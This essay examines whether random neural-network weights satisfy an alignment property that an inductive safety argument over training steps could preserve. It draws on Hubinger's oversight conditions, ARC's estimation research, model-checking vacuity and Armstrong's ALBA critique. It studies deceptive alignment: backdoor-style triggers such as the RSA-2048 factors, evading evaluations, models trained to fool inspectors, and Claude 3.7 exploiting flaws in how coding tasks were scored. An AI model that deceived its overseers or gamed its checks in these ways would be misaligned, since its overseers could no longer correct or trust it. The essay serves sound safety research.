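# Whether a Randomly Initialized Neural Network Satisfies an Alignment Property That Training Could Preserve

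## Random weights, training steps and proof by induction

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does something useful, such as predicting text. Before training begins, developers set the weights to random values, and the result is called a randomly initialized network. It cannot write, plan or lie, and nobody considers it dangerous.

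Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, hope to use this harmlessness as the starting point for an argument in the form of a proof by induction. If the network is acceptable at the start and each training step keeps it acceptable, then the final network is acceptable too, however capable it has become. Most of the difficulty lies in the training steps, but the argument also requires the initial network to be acceptable in a sense that training could preserve. It is less obvious than it seems that a network with random weights meets this requirement.

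### What a network is like before training

He initialization, a common way to set a network's starting weights, draws every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of units in a layer. Each unit adds up n inputs, so without the division by n the signals would grow from layer to layer. The factor of 2 compensates for ReLU, a popular activation function that replaces negative values with zero and so discards about half of the signal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on alignment, uses He initialization in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), where the method keeps the variance of the network's outputs around 1. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain stack of such layers.

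A language model with random weights gives nearly equal probabilities to all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next in a text. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so if the probabilities were exactly equal, each would be 1/50,257. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The starting loss is therefore about ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms).

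Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, make the same calculation for any vocabulary. Under modern ways of scaling the weights, an untrained model's predictions are approximately uniform, and its loss per token is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. They also scored perfectly uniform models on multiple-choice exams. On MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, such a model gets 22.95% of the questions right when it answers by letter. This is exactly the share of questions whose correct answer is listed first, because the scoring rule breaks ties by choosing the first option.

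Measurements on a real network are close to the theoretical result. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) examines a small language model, OPT-125M, at its first saved training checkpoint. The model's vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, so a uniform prediction would have an entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) of 9.011 nats. The entropy of the model's predictions was 98.3% of that value, and the predictions showed no difference between the classes of verbs in the prompts.

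Even when a randomly initialized network's output is close to uniform, it can have consistent biases that nobody chose. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed thousands of random token sequences to untrained models and recorded which token each model ranked first. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, a single token ranked first on as many as 10.2% of the sequences, compared with about one in 50,000 expected by chance. Which token it was depended on the random seed, the number that fixes the random draw. It was token 23,062 with one seed and token 20,694 with another. The effect was far weaker in a small model built like Meta's LLaMA-2, where the top token ranked first less than 0.1% of the time. These results can be consistent with near-uniform output, since an almost flat distribution can have its slight peak at the same token on many inputs.

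### Training steps and checkpoints

Training changes the weights by gradient descent. At each step the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes the loss, and works out for every weight how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. The program then moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

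new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

Training repeats this step many thousands of times. The update rule has no term for safety, honesty or goals, and the network develops as it does because small changes in that direction lowered the loss.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save during training. Most companies keep theirs private, but the research group EleutherAI published a series for its Pythia models, so outsiders can study how these networks change from their random starting weights. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes the Pythia models as ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with checkpoints at logarithmic intervals, close together early in training and further apart later. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) searches the Pythia networks for a record of how common each word is. At initialization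 the search does about as well as a uniform guess, but within a few thousand steps the record is nearly complete.

### Induction and what it asks of an invariant

Training produces a long sequence of networks, each computed from the one before. Proof by induction is a standard method for proving things about such sequences. The base case shows that the first member has a property, and the inductive step shows that if any member has it, the next one does too. Together they prove that every member has the property, without anyone having to examine each one.

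Computer scientists use the method to prove that programs work. Take a loop that adds up a list of numbers:

```
total = 0
for x in numbers:
    total = total + x
```

The proof that the loop ends with the right sum uses an invariant, a property that is true at the start of a process and remains true after every step. Here the invariant is that the total equals the sum of the numbers read so far. Before the first pass, the loop has read nothing and the total is 0. Each pass reads one number and adds it to the total, so the invariant remains true. When the loop stops, it has read the whole list, so the total is the sum of the whole list.

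An invariant therefore has to be true at the start, remain true after every step, and be strong enough to yield the conclusion. It is easy to find properties that meet only some of these conditions. "The total is zero" is true at the start but becomes false once the first nonzero number is added. "The total is a number" holds at the start and after every pass, but it is too weak to prove the conclusion.

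Both failures have counterparts in training. "The network can do nothing" is true of random weights, but training is meant to make it false. "The network turns text into probabilities" stays true throughout training but is useless as a guarantee. A safety argument needs a property that random weights have, that a very capable network could also have, and that would matter if it did. The loop also shows that a base case can be nearly trivial (the sum of no numbers is zero) without spoiling the proof, because the same statement becomes substantial once there are numbers to add.

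ARC explicitly compares its own research program to proof by induction, with randomly initialized networks as the base case. The program aims to estimate how a network behaves by analyzing its weights, without running it on sample inputs. Estimating a network's average output to within an error of ε by sampling takes about 1/ε² runs, each requiring about n² operations in a network of width n. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives algorithms that don't run the network, the best of which needs only about n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer than sampling. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, ARC sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

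The inductive step would update the analysis after every gradient step, which ARC expects to be much harder. The present method assumes that activity inside the network is roughly Gaussian, an assumption that random weights justify but training undermines. The induction would maintain an accurate account of the network from step to step, whether the network is good or bad. So although ARC's base case is a real theorem about random weights, it does not show that they have any good property for training to preserve.

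### The properties in question

Corrigibility is one of a few properties that arguments in this area depend on. A corrigible network is disposed to tolerate or assist correction, modification and shutdown by its overseers. In arguments about training, an overseer is any person, software tool or other model that inspects and judges the network.

Most of these arguments try to rule out deceptive alignment, a failure that is possible because training rewards behavior and different goals can produce the same behavior. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score is the same either way. An agent that learned to seek red things would have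 the wrong goal but would not be deceptive. A deceptively aligned model also has some understanding of how it is being trained, and it behaves well in training so that it can pursue its different goal later, for instance because good scores keep gradient descent from altering that goal.

Acceptability is a broader notion from Paul Christiano, now ARC's executive director. Christiano sets two conditions on it. First, a model that always behaves acceptably and also performs well on average must be good enough. Second, requiring acceptable behavior at all times should not make a hard problem much harder. Ordinary training is meant to handle average performance, while acceptability covers the rare case in which a capable model does something terrible.

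Evan Hubinger used this definition in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, and suggested that acceptability might include corrigibility, non-deception or myopia (roughly, attending to the task at hand and not to longer-term consequences). Hubinger also noted that under it an honest mistake is acceptable, and so is "failing to do anything interesting at all."

On that reading, a randomly initialized network is acceptable from the start and lacks only performance, which training supplies. But the same post suggests corrigibility as one thing acceptability might consist of, and it is much less clear that a network that outputs noise is corrigible. The two parts of Hubinger's description fit together for trained models, but not for the randomly initialized network, which is the base case of the induction.

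### Why follow the whole path

There are good reasons to doubt that examining the finished model could replace a proof by induction over training steps. Even if a model has no intention of hiding anything, it is hard to show by testing that it will keep behaving acceptably. Hubinger considers a model that has a fixed but unknown probability of behaving acceptably on each use. If all values of that probability seem equally likely beforehand, and the model then behaves acceptably m times in a row, the chance of at least one failure in the next n uses is n/(m + n + 1). After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next million uses is still about one half.

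A deceptive model is worse because it can choose when to fail. Hubinger relays an example from Christiano that uses RSA-2048, a huge number published as a challenge, whose factors nobody knew at the time. A model could behave perfectly until those factors appear in its input, which it can check by multiplying them. To trigger the bad behavior, a tester would first have to factor the number. A model might also use a more ordinary signal, such as the date. By 2026 the worry had become less hypothetical. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that AI systems are already fully aware when they are being evaluated, and that one that simply wanted wide deployment would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation.

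An overseer who follows the whole training path starts with a network that presumably can't fool anyone. Each step changes the weights only a little, so each network the overseer checks was acceptable one step earlier and has had little chance to become skilled at deception. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, rules out any general test that decides such behavioral properties for arbitrary programs. An argument about one training path is meant to avoid this limit by covering only the networks on that path.

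Hubinger similarly asks for a guarantee only along paths that the training procedure could take. In his sketch of how this might work, a trusted earlier version of the model helps inspect later ones. If an inspection finds something unacceptable, the developers search the saved versions for the point where it entered and retrain from just before it. The scheme fails if the model can become able to deceive its inspectors between inspections, so it requires that training not move too quickly from harmless networks to dangerous ones.

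ARC's *Competing with sampling* offers a more mathematical version of the same hope. It proposes an "explaining" algorithm that would run alongside training from the random seed onward, building up an account of the network's structure as gradient descent builds that structure. The explaining should take at most a constant multiple of the compute used for training. If it took the same amount, total compute would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. ARC expects to catch deceptive alignment during training if the estimates are good enough, even in a model whose behavior looks harmless on every training input. No such method yet exists for the largest models.

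Unlike ARC's induction, the safety induction also needs its first network to have something worth preserving. Views differ on whether the harmlessness of random weights is an instance of a property that training could preserve, such as corrigibility or acceptability. One view is that a random network is safe, and that the base case requires nothing more. Another is that a random network meets these conditions only vacuously, because it has no dispositions, and so gives training nothing to preserve. A third is that the random weights may already contain something bad, which training would only have to find and strengthen.

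## The view that a random network is a safe place to start

In his work on acceptability, Evan Hubinger gives the safety induction a precise form. The base case requires only that the starting network be harmless, not that it be corrigible, be myopic, or have any other property the overseer will later check for.

### Penalizing descriptions of bad situations

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary (a person or a program) searches for inputs on which a model behaves badly, and training then penalizes the bad behavior. The method fails when nobody can produce the dangerous input in advance, as with the model that behaves badly only when given the factors of RSA-2048. Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe the input instead of producing it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048." Such a description is called a pseudo-input.

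There has to be some limit on what counts as a description. If the adversary could answer "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone," even a good model would fail, because the adversary would be assuming the failure it is supposed to find.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* turns the proposal into a penalty. The overseer is a human who answers questions with the help of the model M itself, a combination that Hubinger writes as Amp(M), for "amplification." Amp(M) describes a situation in which M seems especially likely to act unacceptably, and then estimates two probabilities:

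penalty = P(the situation arises in deployment) × P(M acts unacceptably, given that it arises)

Suppose the overseer expects one input in 1,000 to fit the description, and gives M a 20% chance of acting unacceptably on such an input. The penalty is the product, 0.0002, and M is trained to reduce it along with the ordinary loss. The first factor also keeps the penalty small for most loaded descriptions. An input that would make a good model murderous may be conceivable, but a sensible overseer would consider it extremely unlikely to occur.

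Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compares penalizing the model throughout training with inspecting it occasionally. An inspection may come after the model has become deceptive and begun to hide it. The penalty could keep deception from arising at all, because it would provide a consistent gradient away from deception. To do this from the start of training, the penalty has to work on random weights.

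### The recursion problem

Because the overseer, Amp(M), relies on the model M, a misaligned M may corrupt it. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem and distinguishes it from the oversight problem, which is how even a sound overseer could make an unacceptable model acceptable again.

Hubinger's guarantee covers only the paths that training could take, so he does not have to solve the recursion problem for every possible model. The guarantee can hold even if the scheme would fail on a sufficiently bad model, as long as training never produces one.

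A trusted older checkpoint inspects newer ones to ensure this. Let M_i be the trusted checkpoint, and let r be the smallest number of further training steps after which a newer model could deceive Amp(M_i). The developers train for r − 1 steps and then have Amp(M_i) look for the point at which anything unacceptable entered. It can use binary search, testing the middle checkpoint and then repeatedly testing the middle of whichever half must contain the change. With 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten inspections, provided that once a fault appears, all later checkpoints have it. If there is no fault, a newer checkpoint can become the trusted one.

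The number r measures how long a new model takes to become able to fool the old one, which may be longer than it takes to become unacceptable. A model may therefore become unacceptable between inspections, as long as it does not also become able to hide this from the old model.

Trust in each checkpoint depends on trust in the one before it, back to M_0, the randomly initialized network. The overseer at that point is a human whose assistant outputs noise. Christiano's own scheme for training by amplification starts the same way. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarizes the scheme, gives a short program that starts with a randomly initialized model and repeatedly trains the next model on what a human does with the current model as an assistant. In the comments, one reader asked how a random model could help anyone. Another replied that the human can ignore it,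 so the first overseer is the human alone.

A further comment illustrates this with an example in which the first model is a rock and the human consults two copies of the current model in each round. The first trained model imitates one human. The next imitates a human with two such assistants, or three humans in all, and the one after that imitates seven. After n rounds the model imitates 2ⁿ − 1 humans, which is zero for the rock, at n = 0.

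The recursion problem is therefore absent at the start, because a random model contributes nothing to the overseer and so can neither corrupt nor help it. As training goes on, the model becomes both more useful and more of a risk as part of the overseer. An older checkpoint is safer to rely on but less capable. Hubinger also warns that a deceptive model might be able to hide its deception even from an overseer stronger than itself.

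The commenter who wrote about the rock believed the scheme was safe if each model imitates its overseer, and unsafe if each model tries to maximize the overseer's reward. The commenter objected to the inductive step but accepted a rock as the starting point in both versions.

### Looking for a precursor of deception

Hubinger set out a more formal account around 2020 and published it in 2022. In his account, the overseer checks for a condition that a model would have to lose before it could become deceptive. A model might hide deception too well for a direct check to find it, and such a check would show at most that the model is not deceptive yet.

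Hubinger's usual example of such a condition is myopia. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment makes sense only for a model with something to gain later, and that a model that considers only how best to answer the current question has nothing to gain by waiting. Hubinger wants a condition that is easy for an overseer to verify and easy for training to find. It should also concern the model's internal mechanism, because the only sure way to verify a claim about behavior is to test every input.

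The formal account uses three predicates, each of which is true or false of any given model M:

- S(M): M is not catastrophic. In the main example, M is not deceptive.
- A(M): M really is acceptable. In the main example, M really is myopic.
- O_A(M): the overseer judges that M is acceptable, rightly or wrongly.

S is a weak kind of safety. It does not require the model to be helpful or well-intentioned, since Hubinger leaves that to ordinary training for good performance. He also assumes nothing about models that fail S, because such a model might be trying to mislead whoever examines it.

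Two conditions connect the predicates:

- Basic acceptability: for every M, if A(M), then S(M).
- Basic oversight: for every M, if S(M) and O_A(M), then A(M).

Basic acceptability requires that the condition rule out catastrophe, which even myopia may not do. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the 2019 post that a system with a time horizon of one second would use up the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the next half. A short horizon is therefore not enough, and Hubinger has a stricter idea of myopia, in which a model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what a certain human would say, rather than by the output's consequences.

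Basic oversight requires the overseer to judge harmless models correctly when it passes them. This requirement does not cover catastrophic models, so the overseer does not have to detect a skilled deceiver.

Three yes-or-no predicates allow eight combinations. Basic acceptability removes the two in which a model is acceptable but catastrophic. Basic oversight removes the one in which a harmless model is unacceptable and the overseer passes it anyway. Five regions remain:

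| Region | S | A | O_A | Part of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective model space | yes | yes | yes | where training should stay |
| Overseer-disallowed | yes | yes | no | buffer zone |
| Acceptability-disallowed | yes | no | no | buffer zone |
| Detectable catastrophic | no | no | no | danger zone |
| Undetectable catastrophic | no | no | yes | danger zone |

### Conditions on the path

Training moves a model through these regions, and Hubinger wants it never to enter the danger zone. He divides this requirement into three conditions.

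The **buffer condition** requires that no single training step can take a model from the effective model space into the danger zone. The model must pass through the buffer zone first, which gives the overseer a chance to object while the model is still harmless. If the overseer checks only once every N steps, crossing the buffer zone must take at least N steps.

The **oversight gradient condition** requires every training step inside the buffer zone to take the model further from the danger zone. Hubinger considers "every step" too strict, because training estimates its gradients from random batches of data, and would accept something very close to it.

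**The safe initialization condition.** Training never begins in the danger zone.

The danger zone includes catastrophic models that the overseer can detect, because training could make them undetectable. The penalty favors any change that improves the overseer's verdict, and for a model that deceives badly, the easiest such change may be to deceive better. To an outside observer, it would look as if the overseer had found a problem and training had fixed it.

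Success early in training could also be misleading. A weak model that starts to deceive will probably do it badly, and the overseer may catch it every time. A more competent model might deceive well from the moment it starts, and go straight from the effective model space to the undetectable region. So the buffer has to consist of models that are actually harmless.

The buffer condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, but even a small step could in principle change the model's behavior enough to cross the whole buffer. A wider buffer would help, but it would also exclude more models that are harmless and perform well, so a developer gives up some performance for the extra safety.

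### The induction written out

Let M_0 be the randomly initialized network, and let M_1 through M_T be the networks after each training step. Hubinger's conditions then give the following proof.

1. Claim: S(M_t) is true for every t from 0 to T.
2. Base case: S(M_0) is true, by the safe initialization condition.
3. Inductive step: suppose that S(M_t) is true. Then M_t is in either the effective model space or the buffer zone, because together they contain every model that satisfies S.
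4. If M_t is in the effective model space, the buffer condition says that M_(t+1) is not in the danger zone. So S(M_(t+1)) is true.
5. If M_t is in the buffer zone, the oversight gradient condition says that M_(t+1) is further from the danger zone than M_t was, and therefore outside it. So S(M_(t+1)) is true.
6. Conclusion: S(M_t) is true for every t, and in particular the final network M_T is not catastrophic.

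The invariant is S. The acceptability predicate A appears in neither the base case nor the conclusion, and Hubinger remarks that safe initialization is the only condition that does not depend on the choice of A. The argument therefore does not require deciding whether a network that outputs noise is corrigible or myopic.

A matters in the inductive step because it gives the overseer something to detect before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose basic oversight failed, so that the overseer passed some models that were harmless but no longer myopic. Training could then drift through those models toward dangerous ones, with no penalty to turn it back.

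S also meets the requirements for a useful invariant. S(M_0) may be trivial while S(M_T) is not, just as the formula 2ⁿ − 1 is trivial for the rock but substantial after ten rounds, when it gives 1,023 humans. The proof is still valid when the base case is easy, as with the loop that adds up a list.

A mathematician would instead check whether the inductive step works when it starts from the trivial case. A well-known false proof, which claims that all the horses in any group have the same color, fails this check. A group of one horse satisfies the claim. In a larger group, if one horse is removed, the rest share a color by the inductive hypothesis. The same is true if that horse is returned and a different one is removed. The two smaller groups overlap, so all the horses must have the same color. This argument works for every group size except two, where the smaller groups contain one horse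 each and do not overlap, so the proof fails at the first step from a true base case.

### The first steps away from random weights

The base case places M_0 outside the danger zone but leaves open which of the three harmless regions it is in. If M_0 is in the effective model space, the first step relies on the buffer condition, but if it is in the buffer zone, the first step relies on the oversight gradient condition, which is much harder for an overseer to meet.

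In Hubinger's first example of how the scheme could fail, training begins in the effective model space. A random network would be there only if the overseer judged it acceptable. The overseer in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* is highly uncertain by default and becomes confident only about a model so transparent that the overseer would have noticed any unacceptable behavior. Random weights offer almost nothing to interpret, so this overseer would not pass them, and training would begin in the buffer zone instead.

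If training starts from a random network M_0, the overseer has to supply a useful gradient from the first step, and it probably could not. In the later version of the scheme, the penalty falls as the overseer's probability that the model is acceptable rises. This can guide training only if small changes in the weights change that probability, and near M_0 they would hardly change it. If every weight shifts a little, the result still looks like random weights, so an overseer that gave the first network a 50% chance of being acceptable would presumably give the second one 50% too. Without a useful gradient from the penalty, the ordinary loss alone would determine the direction of training.

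The oversight gradient condition, as Hubinger words it, also fits badly with a random start. A deceptive model has to be fairly capable, and a random network is about as incapable as a network can be. Almost anything it learns therefore seems to bring it closer to dangerous models as well as useful ones. Hubinger does not define distance between models, so another measure might avoid this result. On the most natural reading, though, a random network that strictly satisfied the condition would never learn much.

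The proof can work with a weaker condition. Line 5 requires only that the next model be outside the danger zone, and early in training, distance alone may ensure this. If no path from M_0 reaches the danger zone in fewer than K steps, the first K − 1 steps are safe whatever the overseer does. The overseer's signal has to become useful, and bring the model into the effective model space, before those steps run out. This seems more reasonable to hope for than a good signal at step one. However, nobody knows how large K is, and Hubinger notes some evidence that very large models need relatively few training steps, which would leave the overseer less time.

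Alternatively, the overseer could pass the random network without understanding its internals, because it knows that the weights came from a random number generator and can see that the outputs are close to uniform. Since failing to do anything interesting counts as acceptable, M_0 would then be in the effective model space. But this reason for passing the network weakens as the network learns. Once the network can do more, the overseer has to establish that it is myopic. If the overseer can't do so yet, the network falls into the buffer zone, and the overseer needs a useful gradient after all. Delaying the check for myopia is probably still worthwhile, because a partly trained network has more structure to inspect.

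A poor signal could also do harm. If the overseer's verdict depends on superficial features, training will tend to produce those features. Hubinger describes the possible result as an obfuscated model that passes inspection only because training optimized it to pass. In a comment on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a reader similarly objected that putting the acceptability predicate into the loss could train a model to deceive in ways that are harder to detect.

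Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the predicate has to work only before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, he argued, the problem is ordinary overfitting, because the model isn't trying to trick the overseer. This reply depends on the safe initialization condition, since it would fail if M_0 were already deceptive. The base case therefore matters in practice as well as in the proof, because it gives the overseer a period in which the model isn't trying to exploit its mistakes.

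### Why random weights should be safe

Hubinger thinks random initializations are probably safe, at least when the main worry is deception. To be deceptive, a model needs some understanding of its training process, which random weights are very unlikely to contain. He holds this view even if the weights already contain the basic structure of what could later become a deceptive model, a possibility raised by research on lottery tickets. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) similarly places the start of the risk at the point in training where an AI "develops awareness of its situation."

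Developers draw the initial weights at random, which supports Hubinger's argument. The random number generator has no access to the training data, the loss function or the developers' plans, so the weights could match facts about the training process only by coincidence. Untrained models have biases, and some GPT-2-style networks strongly prefer a single token, but the favored token changes with the random seed and carries no information about the network's situation. Deception would require detailed knowledge of that situation, and more detailed knowledge is less likely to arise by chance.

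This is a good reason to accept S(M_0) when S means "not deceptive." But because it rests on a missing ingredient, we can't use it to predict how soon training will provide that ingredient. Language models learn from text that includes a great deal about how developers train language models.

*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, relies on a similar assumption. It discusses what developers could do with a powerful model that may be seriously misaligned. Distillation means training an initially weaker model to imitate a stronger one's outputs. The developers would choose a weak "or even randomly initialized" model that they are confident is not seriously misaligned, and train it on carefully filtered examples of the strong model's work. They would hope that it learns the strong model's abilities without the misalignment.

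The post assumes the start is harmless when it lists ways this could fail. Some of the examples might contain sabotage too subtle for the filters to catch. Even clean examples might reveal so much about the strong model that training reproduces its internal structure, including its misalignment. Or training might tend to turn any sufficiently capable model into a schemer, a case the post calls "basically hopeless." All three are failures of the inductive step, which a random start does not prevent.

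Redwood Research's central case starts from a base model rather than from random weights. A base model has been trained only to predict text, and repeating that training would cost far more. The safe initialization condition is less certain to hold here. Hubinger names this kind of training, in which developers take a language model such as GPT-3 and then try to make it safe, as a case where the condition might fail. A base model has already learned a great deal, possibly including how its training works. Redwood considers it a good assumption that base models are not coherently misaligned, but only for models not much more powerful than those that existed when it wrote.

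The strategy in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* likewise begins with a pretrained base model. The developers audit the model at several points during the later stages of training. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind training as far as necessary and try again. Anthropic found that partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model were exploiting flaws in the scoring of coding tasks, and partly corrected this by adjusting the training.

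The procedure resembles Hubinger's search through old checkpoints, but it does not rest on a proof. Each round of catching a fault and retraining favors models that get past the audits. Anthropic estimates that developers with a full set of excellent audits might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much loss, but that even a few rounds could be too many with only two or three audits. The strategy mostly does without highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and relies on audits to catch a model that was misaligned from the start.

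## The view that the starting point proves nothing

One natural way to define corrigibility is that a network does not resist correction whenever it could. A randomly initialized network meets this condition, but only because it can never resist correction, since it has no representation of its overseers and no means of interfering with them. Logicians call such a condition vacuously true, meaning that it holds only because the situation it describes never arises.

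An "if P, then Q" statement is vacuously true when P never happens, whatever Q is. A random network can never resist correction, so "whenever the network could resist correction, it does" is as true of it as "whenever the network could resist correction, it doesn't." By this standard the network is both perfectly corrigible and perfectly incorrigible, and an induction could start from either property.

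A bank clerk who has never had the chance to steal may still be honest, because the clerk has beliefs and habits that would lead them to refuse if the chance came. A random network has no comparable dispositions. It could resist correction only if someone changed its weights, and its behavior would then depend on the change.

### How hardware verification treats empty truths

Chip designers run into the same problem in model checking, where a program examines every state that a design can reach and tests whether the design meets a specification. Engineers write the specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The standard example is "every request is eventually granted":

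G (request → F grant)

Here G means "at all times" and F means "now or at some later time." Suppose the circuit shares one memory among several processors, and a mistake in the model means no processor ever sends a request. The specification is then true, and the model checker reports success, although the circuit has never granted access to the memory.

Such a mistake is easy to miss. The model checker produces a counterexample, a run of the design that breaks the specification, when a design fails, but most tools produce nothing to inspect when it passes, as Kupferman and Vardi note in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003). They write that engineers were increasingly aware that a successful check can also hide an error. Beer and colleagues had earlier found an efficient way to detect vacuous passes for a restricted class of specifications, and Kupferman and Vardi extended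 the idea to much more expressive ones.

The method is to replace part of the specification and see whether the result changes. If the specification stays true whatever the engineer puts in place of that part, the part plays no role in the pass. Nobody can try every replacement, but when the part occurs only once, a single replacement is enough, namely the one that makes the specification hardest to meet. In the example, this means replacing "F grant" with "false":

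1. The design passes the original specification, G (request → F grant).
2. The replacement gives G (request → false).
3. "Request → false" is true exactly when there is no request, so the new specification means that no request ever occurs.
4. If the design passes this one too, the original pass was vacuous, and grants had nothing to do with it.

The same test applies to the statement about corrigibility. Replacing "it does not resist" with "false" gives "the network is never able to resist correction." A random network satisfies this stronger statement, so it satisfies the original only vacuously.

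Kupferman and Vardi also want the tool to produce an "interesting witness" for a successful check, which in the example is a run where a request occurs and is granted. For corrigibility, the equivalent would be a network that could resist correction in some situation but doesn't, and no random network can serve as one.

In hardware, a vacuous pass often points to a fault in the design, in the model of its surroundings or in the specification. Neural networks differ because nobody expects random weights to be capable of resistance, whereas a finished chip ought to receive requests. A vacuous pass at the start of training therefore does not reveal a bug, but it is no evidence about how the network will treat correction once it can resist.

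### Overseeing a network that outputs noise

In 2022 the alignment researcher Peter Barnett raised a more practical version of the objection. He considers plans that add an oversight term to the loss so that training never reaches a deceptive model. By his count, nine of the eleven proposals in Hubinger's 2020 overview have roughly this form. Ideally the oversight would run from the start of training, before any model could become deceptive.

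Barnett imagines the overseer as a language model that scores the acceptability of another language model. The overseer has two main tools, and neither works near initialization, when the network is "just a random soup of tensors" (tensors are the arrays of numbers that hold the weights). Interpretability tools search a network for coherent features and algorithms, and an untrained network has none. Adversarial inputs are meant to elicit behavior that exposes a misaligned model, but an untrained model responds to every input with a random string of tokens.

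Barnett thinks a model needs some minimum of capability before oversight, or even "alignment," makes sense. Any human is far more capable than a very weak model, but he argues that this does not make the model easier to oversee if there is nothing to assess. If he is right, an overseer that passes a random network has not made a correct judgment about its alignment, because there was none to judge.

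The network also can't help oversee itself, as many of these plans require. To be useful, it would at least have to understand and write coherent text and have an adequate idea of what people find acceptable. Barnett expects both abilities to come from pretraining on large amounts of text. Even then, the model would need further training to become a useful overseer. One design saves effort by building the overseer as an extra output on the model it oversees, but that output would also start with random weights, so its first scores would be noise.

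Barnett concludes that developers will have to do some pretraining before oversight can begin, and will need another way to ensure that this pretraining does not produce a capable, misaligned model. This leaves a gap in the induction between random weights, where acceptability is trivial, and the later checkpoint where the overseer can start checking it. The induction would have to begin at the pretrained model, where acceptability is no longer trivial and nobody has shown that it holds.

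The gap would do no harm if a model became able to help with oversight well before it became able to deceive. Barnett doesn't estimate when either ability would appear, and he argues from reasoning rather than experiments. The two abilities seem to overlap, though, because a model that knows what people find acceptable also knows what a deceptive model would have to imitate. As Barnett points out, a model can know what humans want without caring about it.

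A reader replied to Barnett that the comparison made them more optimistic about using interpretability during training, but raised a further difficulty. If the model helps to judge itself, then whenever its understanding of people changes, so does its notion of what counts as deceptive or misaligned. That notion feeds into the loss, which changes the model's understanding of people again. This is a problem for an induction because the invariant has to be the same property at every step. "Acceptable" as judged with the model's help after 1,000 steps may not be the same condition as "acceptable" after 100,000.

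### Whether alignment can be separated from capacity

Barnett doubts that "aligned" means anything for a system that can do almost nothing. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong had earlier questioned whether the word has any meaning separate from capability, however capable the system is. He was criticizing ALBA, Christiano's 2016 forerunner of the amplification scheme that starts from a random model.

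ALBA's base case is not vacuous, because it starts from a human. The human trains an agent to choose the action that would get the best immediate feedback from them. This agent is faster than the human but no wiser. Amplification then uses the agent to build a slower system that makes better decisions, for instance by letting many copies of the agent divide up a problem or by giving the human the agent as an assistant. The amplified system takes the human's place and trains the next agent. Christiano hoped that each round would produce an agent that was more capable than the last and still aligned.

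In *ALBA can you be aligned at increased capacity*, Armstrong calls ALBA good in practice but conceptually flawed, because he does not think "aligned" can be defined separately from capacity. His example uses a reward function r, a rule that gives every outcome a score. r matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of, but it may not match in others.

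1. A human, B₀, trains an agent A₁ with a reward function r₁.
2. Amplification turns A₁ into a more powerful system, B₁, which works out a reward function r₂ for the next agent, A₂. The process then repeats.
3. If the humans never look for extreme test cases, the best they can hope for is that the reward functions r₁, r₂ and so on get closer and closer to r.
4. Eventually some agent Aₙ is powerful enough to take over. Its predecessor Bₙ₋₁ fully agrees, because the two share the same objective.
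5. Aₙ pushes the world into circumstances where r no longer matches human happiness, and goes on maximizing r.

Suppose that r depends on how happy people say they are, and that every agent picks the available option with the highest reward.

| Option | Effect on happiness | Reward r | Which agents can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a good film | 2 | 2 | all of them |
| Cure a common disease | 9 | 9 | the stronger ones |
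| Alter people's brains so that they always report joy | −100 | 50 | only Aₙ |

The weakest agent recommends films, a stronger one cures the disease, and Aₙ alters people's brains. They all have the same reward function and choose in the same way. The only difference is that stronger agents have more options. Armstrong attributes the failure to the increase in capacity, since the agent's goal never drifted.

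Let C be the set of options open to an agent, and call r aligned on C if people would endorse the option in C with the highest reward. In the table, r is aligned on the first two options but not on all three. Alignment in this sense depends on both r and C, so it can disappear when C grows even though r stays the same.

Armstrong says the agents became misaligned at Aₙ in one sense, at A₁ in another, and with the human who started the process in a third. Each agent had the same goals as its predecessor, so no single step caused the misalignment. This agreement was an invariant, but it was too weak to prove that the last agent was safe.

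A random network is the zero-capacity case. It outputs noise whatever its input, so in effect it has only one option, which has the highest reward under every reward function. If the noise is harmless, every reward function is therefore aligned on this set under the definition, including one that rewards human suffering.

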